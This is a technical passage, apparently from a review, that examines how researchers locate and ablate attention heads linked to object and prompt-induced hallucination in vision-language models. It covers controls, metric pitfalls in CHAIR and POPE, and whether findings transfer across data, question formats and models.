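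Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, treat attention to the image and attention to text as two mediators. Their method, Owl, divides the average attention per visual token by the average per text token. This ratio tends to be lower at hallucinated words. When it falls below a threshold, Owl adjusts the attention more strongly. Owl then contrasts a version of the model that favours the image with one that favours the text.

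Their graph adds two strong assumptions. It lets prior knowledge affect the answer only through attention, which leaves no role for knowledge stored in MLPs. It also has no arrow from the prompt to visual attention, although a question about a chair clearly affects which parts of the image a model attends to. Yu and colleagues report that increasing visual attention reduces hallucination, but it also shortens the output, which leaves fewer chances for error.

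Their measure of the causal effect ignores the size of any change. A caption scores +1 if its CHAIR score falls and −1 otherwise, so a caption that had no false objects before the treatment always scores −1. If half the captions contain a hallucination and the treatment corrects all of them, the average effect is zero. The change in CHAIR would be more informative. To test the assumption about prior knowledge, a researcher could hold the attention weights fixed and patch only the MLPs. If the hallucinated answer changed, attention could not be the only route.

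## Confirming the located heads during generation

Researchers confirm a ranking of single heads by removing the top heads together and letting the model generate its own answers. This shows what a user would see and how much the heads' effects overlap, neither of which is measured by the heads' individual scores.

### Removing the heads together

A careful confirmation has six steps:

1. Choose the heads and the replacement value on discovery images, then keep both fixed.
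2. Let the intact model answer prompts about new images.
3. Ablate all the selected heads at every step of generation and collect new answers under the same length limit.
4. Do the same with equally many unselected heads from the same layers, and repeat this with several random draws.
5. Vary the number of heads removed.
6. Run the ablated model on tasks that the heads should not affect.

The random heads are a necessary control because removing any ten heads disturbs a model and may make it write less or ignore part of the prompt, either of which could reduce hallucination. Matching them by layer matters because a disturbance in an early layer affects every later one.

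One random group of heads is not enough for comparison. A selected group no different from a random one would still beat five random groups one time in six, and it takes 19 random groups to reduce that chance to one in 20. Using several groups also shows how much the result varies. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a study of how VLMs compare images, compared the effect of its chosen heads with this variation. In models trained on the task, it replaced the chosen heads' attention with that of the base model and measured the share of the training gain that was lost. It also made the opposite transfer and measured the share of the gain that the base model acquired. Random sets of heads gave shares between −0.05 and 0.08. In one trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B, the chosen heads gave 0.42 for the first transfer and 0.39 for the second. In the corresponding version of InternVL3.5-8B, they gave 0.05 and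 0.31, so only the second transfer had a larger effect than random heads.

### The counting study

The study of false counts described earlier, *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* by Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, follows most of these steps. It tested LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with about 7 billion parameters, on CountBench, a counting benchmark of 491 images. The false prompts overstated the count by one to five and used digits, as in "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image". Each model wrote up to 75 tokens, and a program took the first number in the answer, skipping negated ones such as "there are not eight waterlilies".

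Rudman and colleagues first ablated each head on its own and counted how many answers switched from the false count to the true one. They then ablated the top one, three, five or ten heads together. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched.

| Heads removed | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 38.9 | 31.2 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 67.1 | 65.1 |
| 5 | 73.7 | 66.9 | 73.2 |
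| 10 | 83.1 | 3.4 | 77.9 |

Removing LLaVA-OneVision's top three heads one at a time corrected 49%, 38% and 30% of the answers. These figures add up to 117%, so some answers must have been corrected by more than one of these removals. Together, the three removals corrected 72%.

Removing ten heads from Qwen2-VL almost stopped it from giving the true count. Rudman and colleagues suggest that these ten include heads the model needs for generating text in general. In the rest of their study, they removed three heads from Qwen2-VL and ten from the other two models. A study that recorded only how often the model repeated the false count could have missed this damage, because a garbled answer doesn't repeat the false count either.

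| Percentage of answers | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's false count, intact model | 42.58 | 56.51 | 64.10 |
| Prompt's false count, random heads removed | 37.80 | 54.60 | 58.30 |
| Prompt's false count, selected heads removed | 1.42 | 3.22 | 10.19 |
| True count, intact model | 45.68 | 37.70 | 30.54 |
| True count, selected heads removed | 77.80 | 70.66 | 70.90 |
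| Neither, intact model | 11.74 | 5.79 | 5.36 |
| Neither, selected heads removed | 20.78 | 26.12 | 18.91 |

Ablating random heads lowered the rate of false counts by 2 to 6 points, while ablating the selected heads lowered it by 41 to 54. Variation between random draws is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The heads' concentration in the first layer could be a problem, though. That layer contains seven of LLaVA-OneVision's ten heads and two of Qwen2-VL's three. Both models use the language model Qwen2, whose 7-billion-parameter version has 28 layers of 28 heads, so a random draw from the whole network would take about one head in 28 from the first layer. But disturbing the first layer is not enough by itself to correct many answers. When Qwen2-VL's heads were scored individually, 23 of the 28 in the first layer fell outside the top ten, so each corrected at most 5.5% of the answers,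 against 38.9% for the best head.

The last two rows of the table, calculated from the published rates, show that not every avoided false count became a true one. In Qwen2-VL, false counts fell by 53 percentage points, but true counts rose by only 33. Some of the other answers contained no number, and others contained a new wrong number. After the ablation, the number was wrong in 16% of LLaVA-OneVision's answers that gave one, 21% of Qwen2-VL's and 26% of Janus-Pro's. Most of these wrong numbers cannot have come from the prompt. Some may be scoring errors, since the first number in an answer can refer to part of the scene. Still, the ablation looks more successful when measured by the rate of prompt-following than by the rate of true counts.

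### Were the heads tested on new samples?

Rudman and colleagues do not describe using separate samples to choose the heads, decide how many to remove, and measure the effect, so their results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new samples.

The heads' individual scores are consistent with samples of 298 answers for LLaVA-OneVision, 383 for Qwen2-VL and 372 for Janus-Pro. At these sample sizes, the top heads' scores have a standard error of two to three points, so overfitting cannot explain a fall of more than 40 points. The same heads also reduced a similar error about colours on different images. The lower half of the list is less certain. Janus-Pro's sixth to tenth heads corrected 52, 50, 49, 48 and 47 answers, so a new sample would probably replace some of them.

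The way the heads were ablated raises a different question. Rudman and colleagues call it mean ablation, but they averaged over the positions of a single input instead of over many inputs:

$$\mu_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{h,t}$$

Here $a_{h,t}$ is the output of head $h$ at position $t$, and $\mu_h$ replaces it at all $T$ positions. Most positions belong to the image, so with 576 visual tokens and 24 others, 96% of the average would come from the image. At the word "4", the head then produces a vector typical of image positions, which might itself push the model towards the image. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same way had little effect, but probably few of those heads were in the first layer. Repeating the test with zeros, or with an average over text positions only, would show whether the choice of replacement affects the result.

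### Other abilities

On the plain question "How many [objects] are there in the image?", accuracy rose from 76.9% to 81.2% in LLaVA-OneVision and from 78.5% to 79.3% in Qwen2-VL, but fell from 80.3% to 79.4% in Janus-Pro. Accuracy on POPE did not fall in any model. The study also used MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions that combine several skills, and concluded that the ablation does not degrade general performance.

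Neither the counting question nor POPE includes a number in the prompt, so they don't test whether these heads help the model read one. If the ablation stopped a model from reading "4" correctly, the model would have to rely on the image, and the false count would disappear from its answers. Heads in the first layer could plausibly help with reading numbers, because they work on the input vectors before any other layer has combined the image with the text. Asking the ablated model to repeat a number, or to describe "the 2 cats on the left" in a picture of five, would test this.

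There is some evidence that the ablation can also make a model less likely to repeat correct information from its prompt. Rudman and colleagues also gave the models prompts with the true count, written as a digit, and measured the probability of that count as a digit and as a word. In Qwen2-VL, the ablation lowered the probability of the word by 32.6% and raised that of the digit by 13.6%. If both figures are percentage points, the model became 19 points less likely overall to state the correct count. It may have begun its description in another way instead, but accuracy on true prompts is worth reporting in any study of heads that copy.

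### What the heads do

Rudman and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer by whether the model copies the prompt's number and whether it copies its written form. For example, the prompt might be "Describe the 3 cats" when the image shows only two.

| Answer | Number | Written as in the prompt? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 3 cats" | False | Yes | Exact copying |
| "There are three cats" | False | No | Soft copying |
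| "There are 2 cats" | True | Yes | Format copying |
| "There are two cats" | True | No | No copying |

With false prompts, the models hardly ever wrote a true count as a digit, even before the ablation, so digits were a sign of exact copying. Among answers that gave a number, the ablation reduced the share with a digit from 44.0% to 2.8% in Janus-Pro, from 28.5% to 4.5% in Qwen2-VL and from 7.9% to 0.5% in LLaVA-OneVision.

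The three models responded differently to the ablation when the prompt was true. In Janus-Pro, the digit became less likely and the word more likely, so the heads seem to support copying the prompt's format. In LLaVA-OneVision, which rarely uses digits, the probability of the word fell by 18%. Rudman and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the ablation suppresses every form of copying in that model.

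They conclude that the ablation makes Qwen2-VL more likely to copy the prompt's format when it corrects a false prompt. The counting results do not support this, since none of Qwen2-VL's true counts under false prompts used a digit after the ablation. The evidence comes from the true prompts and the colour test, where the share of answers in the prompt's format rose from 40% to 54%.

The heads' attention explains little. LLaVA-OneVision's top head attends almost entirely to nearby text, Janus-Pro's attends mostly to the image, and Qwen2-VL's attends to both. None attends strongly to the number. A search for heads that favour text would have missed Janus-Pro's top head, although removing it corrected more false counts than removing any other head in that model.

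After the ablation, a larger share of the generated words' attention went to the image. At the layer with the largest change, this share rose by 0.121 in LLaVA-OneVision, 0.053 in Qwen2-VL and 0.037 in Janus-Pro. Rudman and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards visual evidence, but it could also be a by-product of the different words in the answer. They note that other heads and layers may also respond to the ablation, and that they did not trace these responses.

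### When other components compensate

Such responses can make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured them in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the logit of the most likely next word with the fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output. The fall should be at least as large as the contribution, because removing a layer can also disrupt later layers that depend on it, but for most prompts and layers the fall was smaller.

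McGrath and colleagues found two reasons. Later attention layers compensate, as described earlier. Late MLPs also normally lower the logit of the most likely word, and they lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that word was missing. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit of "chair", and later components restore 70% of that when the head is removed. The measured drop is then only 0.6, so a head that adds 0.8 would rank higher if nothing replaced its contribution. A small effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head is irrelevant. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that the amount of repair after removing a single head varied considerably between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. In those cases, a driving head could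 look like a resisting one. Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation step, which rescales the remaining contributions when one is missing.

Removing the top heads together prevents compensation only if the group includes the heads that compensate, and a single-head screen is bad at finding them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified eight backup heads for copying a name. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model barely distinguished the backups from other heads, with an AUROC of 0.60. Removing the three main name-copying heads first, then ranking the others by how much their effects grew, raised the AUROC to 0.94. A hallucination study could similarly remove its selected heads and repeat the screen on prompts that still cause errors.

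### Fewer objects in the captions

The hallucination rate can fall without the model getting better at telling objects in the image from hallucinated ones. CHAIR can improve just because captions mention fewer objects.

Suppose ten photographs each contain five labelled objects, and the intact model writes two sentences about each photograph. The first sentences mention 30 objects, 3 of them false. The second sentences mention 20 more, 7 of them false, because these sentences describe the background. Now suppose that removing some heads makes the model stop after one sentence and changes nothing else.

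| | Objects mentioned | False | CHAIR-I | Real objects found, of 50 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 50 | 10 | 20% | 40 | 80% |
| Heads removed | 30 | 3 | 10% | 27 | 54% |
| Intact model, first sentences only | 30 | 3 | 10% | 27 | 54% |

Ablating the heads halves CHAIR-I, although the model makes exactly the same mistakes in its first sentences. The fall in recall is a sign that the lower score may be misleading, and cutting the intact model's captions to the same length shows that the score fell because the captions became shorter.

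Rohrbach and colleagues already recommended measures that count missed objects. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall and caption length for this reason. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) warns that CHAIR depends heavily on length, and reports results for both long and short answers.

Limiting every caption to the same number of tokens is only a partial solution, since captions can still differ in length within the limit, as they did in Sandhu and colleagues' tests of their method. They also applied such limits to two treatments that need no training, SPIN and VCD. SPIN gave worse results than the untreated model at limits of 64 and 80 tokens. VCD, which contrasts the model's predictions with those for a distorted image, had a higher CHAIR-I at all three limits tested. Sandhu and colleagues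 say the most important control they lack is a comparison at truly equal length, with human ratings of quality.

### More "no" answers

On POPE, the corresponding problem is that removing heads can make the model answer "no" more often. Suppose the questions name 100 objects that are present and 100 that are absent. The intact model answers "yes" for 95 of the present objects and 40 of the absent ones, so its accuracy is 77.5%. With some heads removed, it answers "yes" for 80 of the present objects and 15 of the absent ones. Accuracy rises to 82.5% and false "yes" answers fall by more than half, but the model now misses 20 real objects instead of 5.

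Subtracting a single constant from the intact model's logit difference between "yes" and "no" might produce the same figures as ablating the heads. If it does, the ablation has changed only how readily the model answers "yes". To check, a researcher can choose the constant that makes the intact model answer "yes" as often as the ablated one, then compare the two models' accuracy.

Many papers give only accuracy and the share of "yes" answers. Because half of POPE's questions name objects that are present, these two figures are enough to recover both kinds of error:

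$$\text{recall} = \text{accuracy} + \text{yes share} - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{false-yes rate} = \text{yes share} - \text{accuracy} + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In the example, the ablated model's accuracy is 0.825 and its "yes" share is 0.475, which gives a recall of 0.80 and a false-yes rate of 0.15.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) shows how much this matters in practice for treatments that push the model towards "yes". The two right-hand columns of the table come from the formulas.

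| Questions | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" share | Recall | False-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Untreated | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA, adversarial | Untreated | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

VCD raised the share of "yes" answers on both sets. Accuracy improved on the COCO questions, where the model without VCD answered "yes" too rarely, and fell on the GQA questions, where it already answered "yes" too often. The rate of false "yes" answers, the hallucination VCD is meant to reduce, rose on both sets.

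*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a treatment should make "yes" less likely when the object is absent without affecting true "yes" answers. To apply this standard to heads, the researcher records how far the ablation moves the logit difference for every question that the intact model answers with "yes", and compares the true answers with the false ones. An average drop of 1.0 for false answers and 0.9 for true ones would indicate a general shift towards "no", whereas drops of 1.0 and 0.1 would indicate an effect specific to hallucination.

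### Does a successful treatment confirm the location?

Research on editing facts in language models shows that passing all these checks does not prove that the hallucination arises in the treated heads.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues based on causal tracing, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). ROME rewrites part of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. For each of 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew, Hase and colleagues compared the causal tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the effect is large. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect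 raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME edits succeeded at almost every layer they tried, including layers where causal tracing found little. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. In their view, causal tracing and editing address different questions, so a successful edit may add no evidence about where the fact was stored. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong.

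If a treatment can override an error from anywhere, it should work on random heads too. Yang and colleagues and Sandhu and colleagues both tested this by training random heads in the same way as their selected ones, and training the random heads did not reduce hallucination.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that this reply depends on the intervention. Wang and Veitch used a language model with 1,024 heads and a known method for making its answers more truthful. The method uses probes to select 16 heads and adds a fixed direction to the output of each. The selected heads clearly beat 16 random sets. Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed directions with edits optimised for truthful answers. With these edits, the random sets often did as well as the selected heads, and both came close to fine-tuning the whole model. Five of 24 single heads chosen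 at random were also as effective, and none of those five had scored well with the probes.

The first comparison was misleading because the method chose the heads and calculated the directions from the same activations, so heads that scored badly with the probes also received poor directions.

Ablation is much less open to this objection. An optimised edit can write new behaviour into a head, whereas ablation only removes what the head contributes, with no values to tune. With three heads ablated, Qwen2-VL gave the true count instead of the one in the prompt, so the true count must have come from the rest of the network. A matched random control under ablation is therefore better evidence of location than one under training. It shows that the error depends on these heads in particular, but not that it begins there, because removing a head that only passes on a false claim would have the same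 effect.

### A checklist for readers

- Which error does the study measure, and does the conclusion stay with that error?
- Did the researchers choose the heads, the number of heads and all other settings on different images from those used for the final result?
- Did the model write freely, or did it only score a fixed text?
- What replaced the heads' output, and does another replacement give a similar result?
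- Do the random heads match the selected ones in number and layer, and are there enough draws to show how much the result varies?
- How does the result change with the number of heads removed?
- When the false answers disappear, do true answers replace them, or do refusals, vague answers and new errors?
- For captions, do the authors report recall and length, and does the benefit remain at equal length?
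- For yes/no questions, do they report recall and the false-yes rate, or at least the share of "yes" answers?
- Do the tests of other abilities include something the heads probably help with, such as following a true prompt?
- If the paper calls other heads irrelevant, did anyone test them after removing the selected ones?
- If the evidence is a trained or optimised treatment, did random heads receive the same training?

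## Whether results hold on other data, question formats and models

Most searches for hallucination heads use one dataset, one type of question and one model. "This result generalises" can then mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What the researcher reuses | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The heads cause the same error on other images | Heads and model | Images and wording |
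| The heads also cause other errors | Heads and model | Type of error or answer format |
| A related model relies on the same heads | Positions of the heads | The model's training |
| The method also works in another model | Only the procedure | The model and the heads |

Repeating the method in another model is the weakest test of whether results hold, because a new search over a thousand heads can return an entirely different set. When the same heads are tested on new data, two baselines help measure how well they transfer: removing random heads, which gives the effect of any ablation, and removing heads found on the new data, which gives the effect of a fresh search. Suppose that removing heads found with object errors lowers attribute errors by 10 points, removing random heads lowers them by 1, and removing heads found with attribute errors lowers them by 19. The transferred heads then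 achieve (10 − 1)/(19 − 1), or half, of the fresh search's improvement over random heads. None of the transfer tests below includes both baselines.

### Other images

Qian and colleagues tested AD-HH, which masks attention to text in 20 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's heads, on their own captions of COCO photographs. CHAIR-S fell from 52.2% to 33.2% and CHAIR-I from 14.6% to 7.5%. In the original experiment by Yang and colleagues, CHAIR-S fell from 51.8% to 29.6%. If Qian and colleagues used the published list of heads, which seems likely, masking those heads also reduces hallucination on a new sample and with a slightly different prompt. But both groups used COCO photographs, so this doesn't show that the heads matter for other kinds of image.

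Jiang and colleagues found driving heads using MMMC's object conflicts, then removed the same heads on SCI-SemanticConflict, part of a benchmark of self-contradictory instructions. The prompts in this dataset also name an object that the image doesn't show, so they test for the same error. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false premise before and after the ablation, along with the results for MMMC's other conflicts.

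| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations | SCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 → 22.5 | 55.4 → 48.4 | 56.9 → 47.4 | 64.0 → 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 → 25.9 | 55.7 → 44.3 | 58.8 → 55.5 | 44.6 → 39.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 → 22.4 | 65.4 → 33.0 | 67.7 → 47.7 | 94.8 → 76.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 → 42.9 | 84.9 → 59.1 | 80.3 → 62.3 | 94.0 → 75.6 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 → 66.1 | 94.3 → 77.4 | 92.5 → 79.5 | 99.2 → 95.0 |

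Hallucination on SCI fell in all five models, but only by 4 points in LLaVA-7B. That model followed the false premise almost every time before the ablation, so ablating the heads may have weakened its preference for the false object without changing many answers. Comparing the logit difference before and after the ablation would test this.

MACI, which removes the driving heads only when a probe detects a conflict, transferred less well than the heads did. On SCI it achieved 59–81% of the reduction from removing the heads on every prompt, compared with 75–93% on the original object conflicts. The probe probably missed more conflicts in the unfamiliar prompts. It also separated conflicting from neutral prompts less well for attributes (AUROC 0.77–0.89) than for objects (0.89–0.95).

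### Other kinds of error

The attribute and relation columns of the table show whether removing heads found with one kind of false claim also reduces errors on other kinds. In three of the five models, removing the object heads lowered attribute errors by more percentage points than object errors. Relation errors also fell in every model, but by a smaller proportion than object errors. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the heads reflect a broader tendency to follow premises. The results fit that conclusion, but their random-head control covers only object conflicts, so part of the effect on the other conflicts could come from removing 30 to 64 heads, whichever heads they are.

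*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* reports a similar transfer from numbers to colours. The researchers used false counts to find the heads, then removed those heads while the models answered prompts such as "Describe the purple banana" about a banana of another colour. The images came from the colour task of the Visual CounterFact dataset, which has 493 images.

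| Percentage of answers | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| False colour from the prompt | 99.0 → 4.8 | 79.7 → 20.3 | 85.2 → 44.6 |
| True colour | 1.0 → 79.2 | 20.3 → 70.1 | 14.8 → 45.1 |
| No colour | 0 → 16.0 | 0 → 9.6 | 0 → 10.3 |

The models replaced most of the false colours with true ones, although in each model about a tenth or more of the answers no longer mentioned a colour. Unlike the counting experiment, this one had no random-head control, but the effect in LLaVA-OneVision is so large that general disruption is unlikely to explain it. Janus-Pro still repeated the false colour in 45% of cases, compared with only 10% for the false count, so the effect of ablating its heads carried over only partly from counting to colour.

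The prompts in both tasks also put the false word directly before the noun ("the 4 waterlilies", "the purple banana"), so the heads may be specific to that position. A prompt such as "The banana is purple. Describe it." would test this.

The models can still copy some text without these heads. Rudman and colleagues asked them to repeat a sentence such as "There is a dog in the image" if it was true. With the heads ablated, accuracy stayed at 100% in LLaVA-OneVision and 99% in Janus-Pro, and fell from 100% to 96% in Qwen2-VL. The sentences contained no numbers or colours, the words most likely to depend on these heads.

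Liu and colleagues got a different result for attributes. They used POPE's adversarial questions to find sublayers that were more active during hallucination, then scaled down those sublayers on AMBER, a benchmark with questions about objects' existence, attributes and relations. The table gives the change in the rate of false "yes" answers in percentage points, with the relative reduction in brackets.

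| Model | Existence | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −2.2 (10%) | less than 1 | −16.5 (36%) |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −3.0 (15%) | +1.5 | −2.3 (6%) |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −10.8 (42%) | −9.5 (23%) | −6.5 (47%) |
| InternVL3-8B | −3.4 (15%) | −8.6 (17%) | −15.8 (39%) |
| InternVL3-14B | less than 1 | −1.5 (3%) | +1.0 |

They interpret this as selective transfer, meaning that relation errors share a mechanism with existence errors but attribute errors mostly do not. They suggest that relation and existence errors come from expectations about which things occur together, and that attribute errors may come from imprecise visual features.

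The existence results make this hard to accept. AMBER's existence questions resemble the POPE questions that Liu and colleagues used to find the sublayers, so they should benefit most. Yet in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-8B, relation errors fell by a much larger share than existence errors. In InternVL3-8B, attribute errors also fell by more points than existence errors.

The test also used only questions whose correct answer is "no". A model that always answered "no" would therefore score perfectly, and scaling down these sublayers is known to push the models towards "no" on POPE. This push could produce different results for different types of question even if it were equally strong for all of them. For example, if it lowered the logit difference between "yes" and "no" by 1, it would correct a typical relation error that favours "yes" by 0.5, but not a typical attribute error that favours "yes"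 by 2. Adding questions whose correct answer is "yes" and reporting the shift in the logit difference for each type would distinguish this explanation from a shared mechanism.

The disagreement over attributes is smaller than it appears, because the studies may be testing different mechanisms. In the experiments on false premises and false colours, the prompt contains a false claim and the model repeats it. The path from prompt to answer is much the same whether that claim is about an object or an attribute. AMBER's questions contain no claim, so an attribute error there may come from misreading the image.

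### Other question formats

Qian and colleagues asked whether the same heads favour correct answers in different question formats. They ranked all heads by the log-probability increase and correlated the rankings from different datasets. They also turned POPE into a multiple-choice test in which the model has to pick which of four objects appears, or which does not.

| Compared with POPE's adversarial COCO questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat |
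|---|---|---|
| Random COCO questions, yes/no | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Adversarial GQA questions, yes/no | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Multiple choice, COCO | 0.12 | 0.05 |

For Qwen-VL-Chat, the correlation with the ranking from captions was −0.01. Changing the images had little effect in LLaVA, but changing the format had a large effect.

The score probably accounts for part of the gap. It measures how strongly a head promotes the answer's first word, which is "yes" or "no" in one format and a letter in the other. A head that copies the chosen option's letter into the answer would score highly in multiple choice but not on yes/no questions, which have no letter to copy. An earlier head that recognises the object could help equally in both formats, but the score would miss it if it acted through later heads. The low correlations are therefore good evidence that different heads promote the answer in each format,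 but weaker evidence that different heads cause the hallucination. Ablating the same heads in both formats would test this more directly.

Some evidence suggests that results transfer between tasks that share the yes/no format. Qian and colleagues intervened on heads in LLaVA that had been found with POPE-style questions, then tested the model on the MME benchmark's yes/no questions about existence, counts, positions and colours. The total score rose from 540 to 600 out of 800. The gain is encouraging but imprecise, because the score without the intervention had a standard deviation of 40 over three runs.

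AD-HH considerably reduced false objects in captions but had almost no effect on POPE's yes/no questions, where accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the untreated model's on all nine sets. The treatment may rarely have acted on POPE. It acts on a head only when the head's attention to text exceeds 0.4, a threshold that Yang and colleagues chose for long captions, whereas a POPE question is short and only the prompt comes before the answer. The nearly unchanged accuracy fits this explanation, so it doesn't show that the caption heads play no part in yes/no errors. Counting how often the heads passed the threshold on POPE would show whether the treatment acted, and setting their full output to zero would test whether they contribute to these errors.

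On the multiple-choice version, AD-HH raised accuracy from 72.8% to 78.5% on random questions and from 64.4% to 68.1% on adversarial ones. These prompts contain more text, so the threshold may have been easier to reach. But VCD and PAI, two methods that do not select individual heads, raised accuracy on the random questions almost as much, to 78.2% and 78.0%. The improvement may therefore depend little on which heads are selected.

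### Which route the image takes

Qian and colleagues also looked for an explanation in how visual information reaches the answer. They blocked attention to the image from either the output or the question. POPE accuracy below is for the adversarial questions, and the accuracies with the question's attention to the image blocked are calculated from the published drops.

| Model and blocked attention | POPE accuracy | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
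|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 80.9% | 52.2% | 14.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, output to image | 79.7% | 62.4% | 32.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, question to image | 48.9% | – | – |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, none | 80.5% | 43.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, output to image | 80.9% | 78.4% | 48.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, question to image | 50.6% | – | – |

They conclude that the route visual information takes through the models depends on the question. In their interpretation, for POPE the information passes from the image into the question and from there to the answer, while for captioning it also passes directly from the image to the caption.

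The evidence for captions is good, since the share of false objects more than doubled in LLaVA and more than tripled in Qwen-VL-Chat. But two thirds of the objects LLaVA mentioned were real, so the request for a description must have carried a good deal of information about the image.

The interpretation of the POPE result depends on whether the experiment counted the last position of the prompt as question or output. A model produces its first word at that position, and a POPE answer is usually a single word. If the position counted as question, blocking the output's attention to the image could not affect that word, and the small changes in accuracy would only reflect random sampling of answers. Blocking the question's attention would then remove all access to the image, so accuracy would have to fall to chance. If the position counted as output, the result would show that the model can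 answer about as accurately when the output has no direct access to the image.

Salazar and colleagues' comparison of answer formats also supports the idea that image information passes through the question, at least when the prompt lists the allowed answers. A head that moves information from the image into the question could then matter for POPE and barely affect captions. Qian and colleagues found that the heads that take information from the image at objects named in the prompt were largely different from those that do so at objects named in the caption. The two rankings of heads were mostly uncorrelated in both models, although both groups attended more to the image than the average head.

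### Models that share a language model

Attention heads have no natural order, since swapping two heads in a layer together with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Head 24 in the first layer is among the top ten heads for all three models in the counting study, but we can't conclude anything about Janus-Pro from this because its language model, DeepSeek-LLM, has a separate origin. Head positions can be meaningfully compared only between LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, whose developers both started from Qwen2.

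LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share five of their top ten heads, and the same two heads rank first and second in both. Two random selections of ten from 784 heads would share 0.13 heads on average. Seven of LLaVA-OneVision's top ten heads and five of Qwen2-VL's are in the first layer, so some overlap there is likely by chance. But the models share four heads in that layer, and choosing seven and five of its heads at random would produce an overlap of four or more less than 1% of the time. The fifth shared head is in layer 11.

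Rudman and colleagues take this overlap as strong evidence that the language model's heads are mainly responsible, rather than components added for vision. The overlap suggests that both models inherited these heads from Qwen2, but whether the heads override the image may still depend on how each model learned to use visual information. Giving Qwen2 itself a written description of three waterlilies and then asking it to describe four would show whether the heads have the same effect without vision.

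Removing the top ten heads helped LLaVA-OneVision but not Qwen2-VL, so an intervention may not transfer between models even when their head rankings are similar. A more direct test would remove LLaVA-OneVision's top ten heads from Qwen2-VL. A similar comparison for false premises could use Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, which both build on Qwen2.5.

### Early or late layers

The location of these heads in the network differs between studies. In the counting study, the strongest head of each model is in the first layer, and most of the others are in the early and middle layers. Jiang and colleagues found driving heads mainly in the middle and later layers of five models, and Yang and colleagues found hallucination heads in the same region of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

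The type of error cannot fully explain this, because the first two studies both used prompts with false claims. The choice of model is also unlikely to explain it, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the direct successor of Qwen2-VL-7B and has the same number of layers and heads.

The interventions differ more. Rudman and colleagues' ablation changed a head's output at every position. In the first layer, this can remove what the head adds at the number in the prompt before any later layer uses it. Jiang and colleagues' patching formula does not specify the positions. If they patched only the last position, to avoid having to align questions of different lengths, a first-layer head that acts at the false word would score near zero, however important it was.

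The scoring methods may contribute to the difference. Early heads often do general processing needed for every word, and the subtraction in Yang and colleagues' contrastive score would remove much of their effect. The counting study does not use this subtraction. The task could also matter, if models process a digit in the prompt at an earlier stage than they compare an object's name with the image.

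One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. "Describe the 4 waterlilies" and "Describe the 3 waterlilies" have the same length, so a researcher could patch every position between them in Qwen2-VL and compare the resulting ranking with the one from ablation. If the first-layer heads stayed at the top, the task would be the likely cause of the disagreement, whereas if they dropped out, the likely cause would be the original ablation. Until someone runs such a test, "early" and "late" are better read as results of particular procedures than as facts about where hallucination arises.

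### Different architectures

Liu and colleagues compared whole sublayers in models that use different language models and add the image in different ways. They report that, across these models, the sublayers they associate with hallucination are in the early and final layers, while the "grounding" sublayers are in the middle and later layers. They conclude that this layout arises during training and does not depend on a particular architecture.

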